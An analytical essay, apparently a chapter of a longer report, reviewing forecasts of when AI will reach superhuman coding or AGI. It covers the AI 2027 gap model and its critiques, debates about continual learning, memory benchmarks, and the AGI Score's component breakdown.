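*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, tried to estimate how long that kind of difficulty would last. It forecast when a "superhuman coder", a forerunner of the group's later Automated Coder, would arrive. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the leading AI company's best engineer can. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run thirty times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working thirty times as fast as the best of them. The AI doesn't have to decide what research to do, so the milestone is well short of AGI.

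The forecasters started from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, such as making a model's code run faster. The median professional scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI had about 0.6. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best person. They assumed that scores would follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of about 2, which projected a score of 1.5 in 2026. Each forecaster then adjusted that date by judgement. Lifland's 80% interval for saturation ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

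RE-Bench tasks are short and tidy, with a score to guide the AI. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore listed what else an AI that had saturated the benchmark would still need, as a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the one before. They estimated the months between milestones at the 2024 rate of progress, and so did forecasters from the company FutureSearch. The table gives each median, with the 80% interval in brackets.

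| Gap | What closing it requires | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | No tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
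| Parallel projects | Several projects that have to work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | The actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Thirty times as many agents as engineers, each thirty times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
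| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The time-horizon entry is a small trend extrapolation. Lifland's middle estimates put the 80% horizon of an AI that saturates RE-Bench at about 2.7 hours and the horizon it would need at about 89 hours. That increase takes five doublings, or 15 months at three months each, which is close to the 18 months his simulation gave.

Most of the other entries are based on much less evidence. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed that losing the ability to make many attempts and keep the best-scoring one would set an AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real projects are even vaguer, and then by 10% to 50%, because an AI that could already handle huge projects would have learned part of the skill. He asked a chatbot to combine the ranges and thought its answer, 0.8 to 45 months, seemed about right. Each step is a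 guess, but showing the steps lets readers disagree with them one at a time, which they couldn't do with a bare "six months".

The model converted 42.5 months of progress into calendar time by allowing for AI speeding up its own development. It assumed that half of all progress came from algorithms and half from computing power, and that AI sped up only the algorithmic half. Lifland's central estimates put algorithmic progress at about 1.2 times its 2024 rate when RE-Bench is saturated and 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. The overall rate therefore rises from (1.2 + 1) / 2, or 1.1, to (8.5 + 1) / 2, or 4.75. If the algorithmic rate rises exponentially between the two points, the 42.5 months of progress take about 22 calendar months.

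Lifland's middle date for saturation was around the end of 2026. Adding 22 months gives autumn 2028, and the model then subtracts about a month because companies have better systems internally than they have released. The full simulation gave a median of December 2028.

This hand calculation is approximate, because the medians of skewed distributions do not add up to the median of the total. Lifland's estimate for feedback loops has a median of six months, but its upper tail is so long that the mean is about 21 months. A few gaps that turn out very large can delay the forecast date by years, which is why his 80% interval ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050.

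### FutureSearch's longer estimates

FutureSearch's total is 75% higher than Lifland's, though its forecasters expected the time-horizon gap to close sooner than he did. The whole difference comes from the other six rows, which cover what the measured trend leaves out. Those rows add up to 61.9 months for FutureSearch, 24.5 for Lifland and 16.6 for Jurkovic, a nearly fourfold range among forecasters who broadly agreed about the trend.

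The forecasters' estimates differed by the most months on feedback loops. FutureSearch noted that AI agents working on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. An agent that relies so heavily on its score may do badly when none is available. The forecasters also expected real projects to involve dozens of people whose wishes conflict and change. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch added that even a simple instruction to speed up some code requires a team of agents to choose an approach, divide the work and combine the results. Its median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2032 within its model, and 2033 after allowing for events outside the model.

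A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the method because people are bad at guessing which abilities a task requires and keep finding new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply was that with earlier benchmarks it had generally been clearer that solving them would fall far short of superhuman coding or AGI, although people had once thought that solving chess would take AGI. Lifland allowed only 5.5 months, or 13% of his total, for missed gaps, which looks low given how often people have misjudged what a test would prove. But several gaps that forecasters named before 2025 closed much faster than they expected, so the errors do not all point towards later dates.

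### titotal's critique and the authors' replies

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, published a long critique of the supplement's code. It focused on a simpler model in the same supplement, which added no separate time for gaps. That model extended METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes to whatever task length a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose six weeks of work, while Lifland chose ten years, a high figure meant to account for the gaps the model left out.

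The forecasters gave a 40% to 45% chance that growth would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then even infinitely many take only

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, an AI's horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, and the median was 2035. titotal accepted that a curve can be a fair approximation over a short stretch even if it later becomes absurd, but saw no good reason to choose this one.

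METR's data could not provide a reason. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to its eleven points, and both matched about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Even the supplement's "exponential" case accelerated, because the model added AI's speed-up of research on top. When titotal ran that speed-up backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools helped by 3% to 30%.

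The gap model included an S-shaped curve for RE-Bench, but the simulation used the forecasters' own dates for saturation instead. titotal also regarded the gap estimates as guesses about a technology that did not yet exist, with no data to check them against.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical output, and that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. They defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement. They also still thought accelerating growth was plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Lifland's revised model still gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 without assuming accelerating growth. They called their forecast the "least bad" available and asked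 critics to produce a better one.

This is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but it does not make the dates much more reliable. titotal drew six curves from assumptions that sounded defensible, and their dates for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Lifland agreed that having so many freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the result. The dispute gives less reason to doubt the gap table than the curves, because readers can at least see the table's assumptions row by row.

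Lifland had already revised the model in May, after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. The biggest change was to account better for research getting harder as it advances. The revision moved the gap model's median from December 2028 to March 2030. This fifteen-month shift came within a few weeks, with hardly any new evidence about AI itself, which shows how much the forecast depended on the modelling. The group later replaced both models.

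## Mid-2025: the argument from learning on the job

Lifland and Jurkovic's table had no row for learning on the job. The closest row was specialisation, for which Lifland allowed 1.7 months. Two months later Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued that models' inability to learn on the job was the main thing keeping them from replacing office workers. He gave even odds that AI would have the ability by 2032.

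### What a model keeps

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The weights normally don't change after a company releases the model. Anything the model learns after that is stored in its context, the text it works from during a session, which includes its instructions, any files, the conversation and its own reasoning. The next session starts with the same weights and none of that context.

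Models do learn from context, often quickly. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel described writing with a model one passage at a time. Its first few suggestions were bad, but they became good after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. In the next session he had to start again. Models can also lose what they learned during a long session, because a context has a maximum length, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code make room by replacing the earlier part with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code often undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

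The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares a model's weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and its context to working memory. Patel quantified the difference when he interviewed him in October 2025 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and the weights of the 70-billion-parameter version can store about 0.07 bits per training token. In use, the model holds about 320 kilobytes for each token of context, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than understanding, but they fit with the fact that models answer questions about a chapter much better when the text is in their context.

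A new employee also starts with general knowledge and no experience of the firm. Over six months she learns which clients dislike phone calls, which deadlines must be met and why the last attempt at a new filing system failed. She remembers this without writing most of it down or rereading it every morning. A model relying on context would need the whole record. If she reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day, six months of work is about 2.5 million words, or 3.3 million tokens. At Llama 3's rate of memory use per token, this would take up about a terabyte of fast memory for one worker. Newer models store context more compactly, but they still have to find the relevant detail in all of it.

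### Patel's case against early automation

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy interview transcripts, find clips worth posting and help write essays. These are short, self-contained jobs that begin and end in text, so a language model ought to do them well. He rated the results five out of ten. He still hired a person to tidy the transcripts, because a person notices what Patel and his audience like and gets better at the work. He could teach a model only by rewriting its instructions.

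He compared this to a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and gives the next one notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. The analogy works best for skills that are hard to put into words, and less well for things like a firm's expense rules, which a model can read.

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told Patel that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data about white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case, because models might do many of the separate tasks tolerably but could not build up the background knowledge that makes an employee useful.

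He gave even odds to each of two forecasts. The first was that by 2028, AI would do a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He expected this to take a while because a model might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and because no collection of recorded computer use was comparable to the internet's text. The second was that by 2032, AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar role. For example, an AI video editor would understand his channel after six months as well as a human editor would.

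Patel did not base the second date on an estimate of the research required. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models, but he pointed out that seven years is a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. In October he told Karpathy that he had no idea whether continual learning would take 5, 10 or 50 years. His essay gives good reasons to think the lack of continual learning matters, but very little reason to prefer 2032 to 2028 or 2040.

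Despite his 2032 bet, Patel called superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome". Like Todd, he expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall after 2030 as growth in training computation slowed. He also thought that solving continual learning would have sudden effects, because copies of one model could work in every occupation and pool what they learned. Patel has since changed his mind, but his June 2025 essay is still the clearest statement of the problem.

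In a later essay, reposted by Grilo (2026) in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that AI companies were training models in one skill after another, which would make little sense if they were close to a system that could pick up those skills at work. This is decent evidence that nobody expected such a system within months. It is weaker evidence about 2029, because a company that expected one in three years would still want to sell useful models until then.

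### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on computer vision for self-driving cars. He told Patel that AI agents would need about a decade to become something you would hire in place of an employee or intern. He said they lacked intelligence, handled images and other media poorly, couldn't reliably operate a computer, and didn't remember what people told them.

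When Patel asked why it would take ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy said he was drawing on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field succeed and fail. The problems seemed solvable to him but hard, and "it just feels like a decade to me." His list of missing abilities therefore comes with a date based on intuition, though he has long experience in the field. At OpenAI, years before language models were good enough, he had worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. Random clicking almost never earned a reward, so the agent had almost nothing to learn from. He concluded that researchers had several times tried to build complete agents before they had the necessary parts.

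He thought models might need something like sleep to learn continually. People seem to turn the day's experience into lasting changes in the brain overnight, while a model starts each session unchanged by the last. He imagined a model that would review what had happened, write itself practice material, and train on it. The result might be a small set of extra weights for each user.

He was also unimpressed by reinforcement learning as a way of learning from experience. A model makes hundreds of attempts at a problem, gets a single mark for each, and strengthens every step of the successful ones, including the mistakes, whereas a person who solves a problem goes back over it and works out which parts helped.

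Some of Karpathy's doubts came from writing nanochat, a small, complete program for building a chatbot. Coding agents kept trying to restore a standard component that he had deliberately replaced. He took this as a sign that models were bad at code nobody had written before, which is the kind AI research needs, and he said it was part of why his timeline was longer than others'. This part of his case has become outdated the fastest. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program he later published in which an agent edits a training script, tests the change, and keeps or discards it.

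### Bouchard's argument from inefficient learning

In late 2025, Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the far stronger claim that the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is less than 0.1%, and perhaps less than 0.01%. Bouchard argued that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data and that current AI learns extremely slowly.

The main example was AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. After imitating a large collection of human games, it played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard compared this with a deliberately exaggerated case, a person who plays sixteen hours a day from birth and turns professional at 35. That is about 23 years of play, so even this person would have learned about 2,500 times faster.

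If AI needs thousands of times more data than people, developers could in principle supply it. Bouchard gave several reasons why they can't:

- According to the philosopher Toby Ord, scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as companies already had would take five times the world's electricity.
- For many skills the data does not exist. There are few recordings of psychotherapy, for instance, because the sessions are private.
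- Much work keeps changing, so a slow learner would always be out of date. Professional players may have learned to beat AlphaStar once they had met it often enough.

Bouchard argued that even if AI could learn continually, it would learn too slowly to be competent at most jobs.

AlphaStar is a poor guide to current models, however. It began with no knowledge beyond StarCraft, whereas a person comes to the game knowing what a map, an army and an ambush are. Language models get a lot of this background from pretraining, so the fair comparison is how fast they learn something new after that. GPT-6 Astra usually learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median person. Most jobs are more complicated than those games, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a several-thousandfold disadvantage.

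The private-data argument holds up better, but it still doesn't support a figure as low as 0.1%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that researchers find a much more efficient way for AI to learn by 2032, and a 10% chance that AGI follows in time if they do. That route alone gives 0.5%, five times Bouchard's upper limit. In a separate essay listing unsolved research problems, Bouchard wrote that it was impossible to say whether AGI was 30 years away or 120, because nobody can predict basic science. If basic science is that unpredictable, it is hard to be 99.9% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next seven years.

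### Work that does not need it, and ways around it

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with much of Patel's essay and also gave a median of roughly 2032 for when AI would have drastic effects. But in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he argued that something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding AI back at most useful tasks. In mid-2025, agents could not match a programmer given three hours to work on a problem. Nobody learns a job in three hours, so the agents must have been failing for other reasons, such as getting confused.

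Job knowledge still matters a lot, as the slow work of outside contractors on METR's software suggests. Patel is right that an employer would notice an AI's lack of it. But an AI that works quickly and cheaply might be worth using anyway, just as firms use contractors who never learn the business as well as its employees do.

Greenblatt also thought that reinforcement learning could come to resemble the way people learn at work, which he described as noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI was worse than people at judging its own results and learned less from each one, but he regarded these as differences of degree, and AI was improving at both. For Patel's podcast tasks, he guessed that simple fine-tuning (further training on examples of the work) and a little reinforcement learning would be enough, but companies hadn't made this easy for customers.

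He expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning from few examples. He estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, and that the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person, for the same computation per example, would therefore be vastly superhuman almost at once. If he is right about the order, AI does not need human-level learning efficiency to automate research.

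Replying to the same essay, an *AI 2027* author suggested that a company could work around the problem with extra training every week, and later every day, using more and more data from the model's real work. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. His date was earlier mostly because he expected AI to be speeding up its own development by then, so his forecast is little evidence of how hard the problem is at the ordinary pace of research.

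Others hoped the ability would emerge by itself, as learning from context had during pretraining. A model rewarded for remembering things across many sessions might learn to keep useful notes or even retrain itself. Karpathy was doubtful when Patel put this idea to him.

### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

In August 2025, Greenblatt lowered his own forecast for reasons other than continual learning. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reduced his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. A straight line between the new figures gives about 30% by the end of 2030.

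At the beginning of the year he had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce a jump, perhaps to time horizons of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. The time horizon measured by METR had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, so progress was fast but there was no jump. He guessed that the doubling time would average 170 days over the next two years.

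At that rate, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability after 8.6 doublings, or about four years. For this to happen by the start of 2028, each doubling would have to take 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. He then added time for what the trend leaves out. His median estimate was about two years to get from reliable month-long tasks to fully automated research engineering, and he allowed another three months to a year and a half for the rest of AI research. So the August update came from trend data, but the forecast still included a gap analysis, with dates he set by judgement.

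Greenblatt's trend proved too slow. At 170 days per doubling, AI would not have completed week-long tasks until about July 2027, but The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra could already do so in 2026. His allowances for the later steps remain untested.

### Learning quickly and remembering

Patel and Bouchard were mostly concerned with different abilities. Sample efficiency is how much a system improves from each example, and lasting memory is whether it keeps that improvement a month later. Pretraining produces lasting knowledge but requires enormous amounts of data. Learning in context takes only a few examples, but the effect ends with the session. A saxophone pupil has both abilities, improving after a few tries and keeping the improvement the next day.

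Current models are much better at picking up a pattern from a few examples than at storing new memories. In October 2025, leading models could already do the first, but they got zero for the second on the AGI Score. Astra showed the same imbalance on ARC-AGI-3, scoring more than a third lower when it had only its own notes to rely on.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, comes with a compact definition of what continual learning involves:

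(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the model's weights, s for whatever the agent keeps outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, and e for new experience. U is the method that turns experience into changes. Memory files leave θ alone and change s, while retraining changes θ. Researchers have also built learned memory modules, extra sets of numbers that store new knowledge while most of the network stays fixed.

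### What memory files achieve

Memory files are the simplest and most widely used approach. The agent writes down facts, lessons and procedures, and the software around the model loads the relevant ones into its context when a new task begins. People can read and correct the files.

Keeping a record of feedback can help an agent with fixed weights a lot. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), one such agent stored whether its work had passed and any corrections it received afterwards. Running on Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as an agent that could only look things up in an unchanging collection, and it completed 22 of 84 tasks that had previously gone unsolved.

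How much of an agent's success comes from learning is harder to measure, because a better model does better work whether or not it remembers anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

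If a system scores 40% without experience and 55% with it, for example, the gain is 15/60, or 25%.

In one of the six settings, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and earns more for using fewer queries. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but dollars for everything else. An agent that works this out early can avoid many queries, but a reorganisation halfway through makes part of what it learned wrong.

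The best system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history kept in its context, gained 25.4%. When the same model had to keep its own notes, the gain fell to 18.2%. A more elaborate system that maintained a playbook of lessons cost the most to run and gained 8.6%. Agents often kept wrong early conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong, and they applied outdated knowledge after changes. In the epidemiology setting, spurious correlations misled every system, and none learned much. Keeping everything in context was feasible because the sequences were only tens of problems long, but it would not be feasible for six months of work.

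The *Continual Learning Exam* uses longer and more realistic assignments. Each of its 120 tasks is a single job with five levels, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's team depends on an old processor design. The agent first has to find out which later bug fixes matter, then diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, check the security of the result and write a notice for customers. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try at each level.

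These scores don't establish that the agents failed to learn. An agent that had a 75% chance of passing any level it reached, and learned nothing, would finish 0.75⁵ of the tasks, or 24%, and pass about 46% of the levels. Opus 5's results are close to those figures. Passing a level also requires meeting all of its criteria, of which there are about 27 on average. The exam shows that agents often fail somewhere in a long series of professional assignments. Its creators acknowledge that finding out how much memory helps the agents would require running the same agents with their memories reset before each task.

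Qin and colleagues made that comparison for machine-learning research in November 2026. Five agents worked through series of related problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. Each agent was tested both with its session and files from earlier problems and starting afresh. After a quarter of the time, agents scored an average of 24.0 points out of 100 higher with experience than without it. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with experience.

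Experience helped the agents mainly by getting them started sooner. Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes earlier, and Sonnet 4.6 produced its own 8.6 minutes earlier. Qin and colleagues also gave agents notes from related problems, notes from unrelated ones, or no notes. Relevant notes changed how the agents began and what they tried, but did not reliably improve the final result. The time saved is useful to an employer, but we expect people's work to get better with experience as well as faster, and the agents' work mostly didn't get better. Half an hour may be too short a test, because a fresh agent can rediscover what it needs in that time. Starting from nothing would be a much bigger disadvantage on a project lasting months.

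### Changing the weights

All these tests kept the models' weights fixed. Changing the weights is closer to what Karpathy had in mind, and it could teach a model skills that are hard to write down. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989. A neural network stores many things in the same weights, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned earlier.

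In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues measured the problem in a language model. After ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, its score on older general-knowledge questions dropped by 89%. Training only a small set of added weights, much like the personal weights Karpathy imagined, still produced a drop of 71%. They then tried a learned memory module, which has many slots but uses only a few at a time. When they updated only the slots that a new fact activated unusually strongly, the model learned just as much and its score dropped by 11%. This is a large improvement, but the test covered only facts for answering questions, which are much simpler than the habits and judgement people acquire in a job.

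Another approach puts a small network inside the model and adjusts that network as the model reads, so that the model can compress a long text instead of storing all of it. Researchers call this test-time training. The *Continual Learning Exam* paper points out that it leads to continual learning only if the adjustments persist for later work. Asawa and colleagues left such methods out of their benchmark and hope that other researchers will add them.

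A model can also help to write its own training material. In 2025, researchers at MIT trained a model to turn a passage into study notes and then fine-tuned it on those notes. It answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it was trained on more passages, it forgot the earlier ones.

In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues went further and let a model edit its weights directly. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the model had 27 billion parameters and access to its own graded answers to maths problems. It compared its finished answers with those that had run out of space, found an internal pattern that distinguished them, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite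 Their Own Weights*, reports that the researchers also damaged models and had them repair themselves, and that larger models did this better. Downes thinks the work may come to be seen as a turning point.

The result is impressive because the model made a lasting change to itself without a training run. But the change corrected one general bad habit, and the model found it by comparing answers that somebody had already graded. An employee learning what a client wants gets a few vague reactions over several months. No published test has yet shown a model turning feedback like that into lasting changes in its weights.

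## October 2025: AI scored on ten human abilities

In the same month that Karpathy put useful AI agents a decade away, a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tried to measure how much AI still lacked. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its abilities and its skill at each. On the paper's AGI Score, GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. Adam Khoja, a co-author, and Laura Hiscott of the magazine AI Frontiers then judged how hard it would be to gain each part of the missing 43 points. Their gap analysis covered AGI as a whole, while Lifland and Jurkovic's table went no further than coding.

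### Abilities borrowed from intelligence tests

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of test results. They gave people many tests and looked at which scores rose and fell together. For instance, if people who are good at repeating strings of digits also tend to be good at repeating strings of words, both tasks probably depend on a single ability. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory.

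Hendrycks and colleagues drew ten components from the broad abilities and made each worth ten points.

| Component | One of the tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
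| Working memory | Answer questions about a film after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name someone you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

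The paper describes the tasks but doesn't set fixed questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes the score hard to inflate by training on the answers, especially if graders reword their questions. But two honest graders may disagree by several points, which would matter a good deal for a system near the 95% threshold.

The theory is also less secure for machines. In people, the abilities are correlated, so a few short tests reveal a lot about someone's other abilities. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination that no healthy adult shows. The theory is still a sensible guide to what to test, but a good result on one task is weaker evidence of an AI's other abilities than of a person's.

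Hendrycks and colleagues also chose the equal weights themselves, to reward breadth, rather than taking them from the theory. They accept that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine components shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51%.

A perfect score is more demanding than "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastery of all ten components, which most graduates don't have. But the score leaves out physical skills and the specialised knowledge that people use in their jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat AI that can do all AI research by itself as a separate milestone, which might come before or after AGI.

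### Where GPT-5 gained its thirty points

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven of the ten components. It gained seven points in on-the-spot reasoning, six each in mathematics and hearing, four each in vision and in reading and writing, two in working memory and one in general knowledge. Ten of these thirty points came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked entirely.

The score didn't change in the other three components. Neither model could store new memories. Both could retrieve ideas fluently, which earned them four points for memory retrieval, but neither got any of the four points for avoiding made-up answers. Both could read, write and do sums quickly, but they got nothing for the other seven speed tasks, which include reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer.

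These three components account for 23 of GPT-5's 43 missing points. The published scores are whole points, so small improvements may not show up. Still, a forecaster who assumes the rise from 27% to 57% will continue is relying on progress in abilities with fewer and fewer points left to gain.

### Sorting the gaps by difficulty

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, divide advances in AI into three sizes. The smallest is "business-as-usual" research and engineering, which improves systems gradually. A "standard breakthrough" is comparable in scale to OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and a "paradigm shift" to pretrained Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. They conclude that business as usual will probably close every gap except memory storage, which needs a standard breakthrough.

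Khoja and Hiscott argue that the remaining gap in reasoning is mostly a problem of perception. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words instead of the picture. An engineer also found that enlarging ARC puzzles made models much worse at them, although the logic was the same. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three generations of ARC tests, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Khoja and Hiscott were probably right that closing this gap would not need another breakthrough, since nobody has pointed to one.

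They thought hearing had lagged because the large companies had not made it a priority. Sesame AI, a small start-up, had built far better voice models than the leading companies, so the methods evidently existed. Known techniques were improving speed every year.

Both of these arguments are plausible, but they are more about product decisions than intelligence. A company that expects no profit from a model's sense of rhythm may not try to improve it for years, which could delay a high AGI Score without delaying anything most people care about.

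### Vision, physics and made-up facts

The essay's evidence on vision includes SPACE, a set of spatial reasoning tests from Apple. On part of it, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. At that rate, models would have matched people around June 2026. However, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Rapid progress on one visual test doesn't guarantee that models can do every simple visual task.

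MindCube tests spatial memory. A model sees a few photographs of a scene and has to work out where things are, including things hidden from view, and how the scene would look from another position. GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. People score about 95% on a subset of the questions, and in July 2026 Epoch AI still described leading models as far below human performance. A straight line through the two models' scores reaches 95% around September 2027, so models could be far behind people in 2026 and still catch up well before the decade ends.

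The case for business as usual is much weaker on intuitive physics. In IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, models watch a video and judge whether the events are physically possible. The best models in October 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to raise this score too, but this was only a hope, because there was almost no past progress to extrapolate from. LeCun's view that models need a different way of learning about the physical world would explain the result just as well.

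Whether a model can judge if a video is plausible hardly matters for the forecast, because this is one of five tasks that share the four points for visual perception. A model could fail it completely and still score above 95%. But a robot that could not tell whether a shelf was about to collapse would be much less useful than you would expect from its AGI Score.

There has been some progress since. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety began running its own vision tests, including tests of navigation and intuitive physics, on each leading model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first, and on some of the centre's text and vision tests it beat models only weeks older by more than ten points, according to the centre's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. We would expect gains of that size from an ordinary new release if business as usual were enough to close most of the visual gap.

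Khoja and Hiscott used SimpleQA to assess hallucination, meaning confident false statements. SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of short, obscure questions that models answer without the internet. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions. Anthropic's Claude models gave far fewer and came close to the human rate. A model can lower its rate by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which requires better estimates of its own accuracy but not necessarily more knowledge.

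AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 72.1% accuracy in November 2025, so it got at most 28% wrong. But Google measured this on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test, so the figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's. Anthropic's lower rate of false answers is decent evidence that known methods help, but it deserves less weight than Khoja and Hiscott give it, because this fault has lasted longer than any other on Marcus's list.

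### Testing the forecast

Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that rate, the next 38 points would take about 37 months, until September 2028, which is close to Khoja's 50% date.

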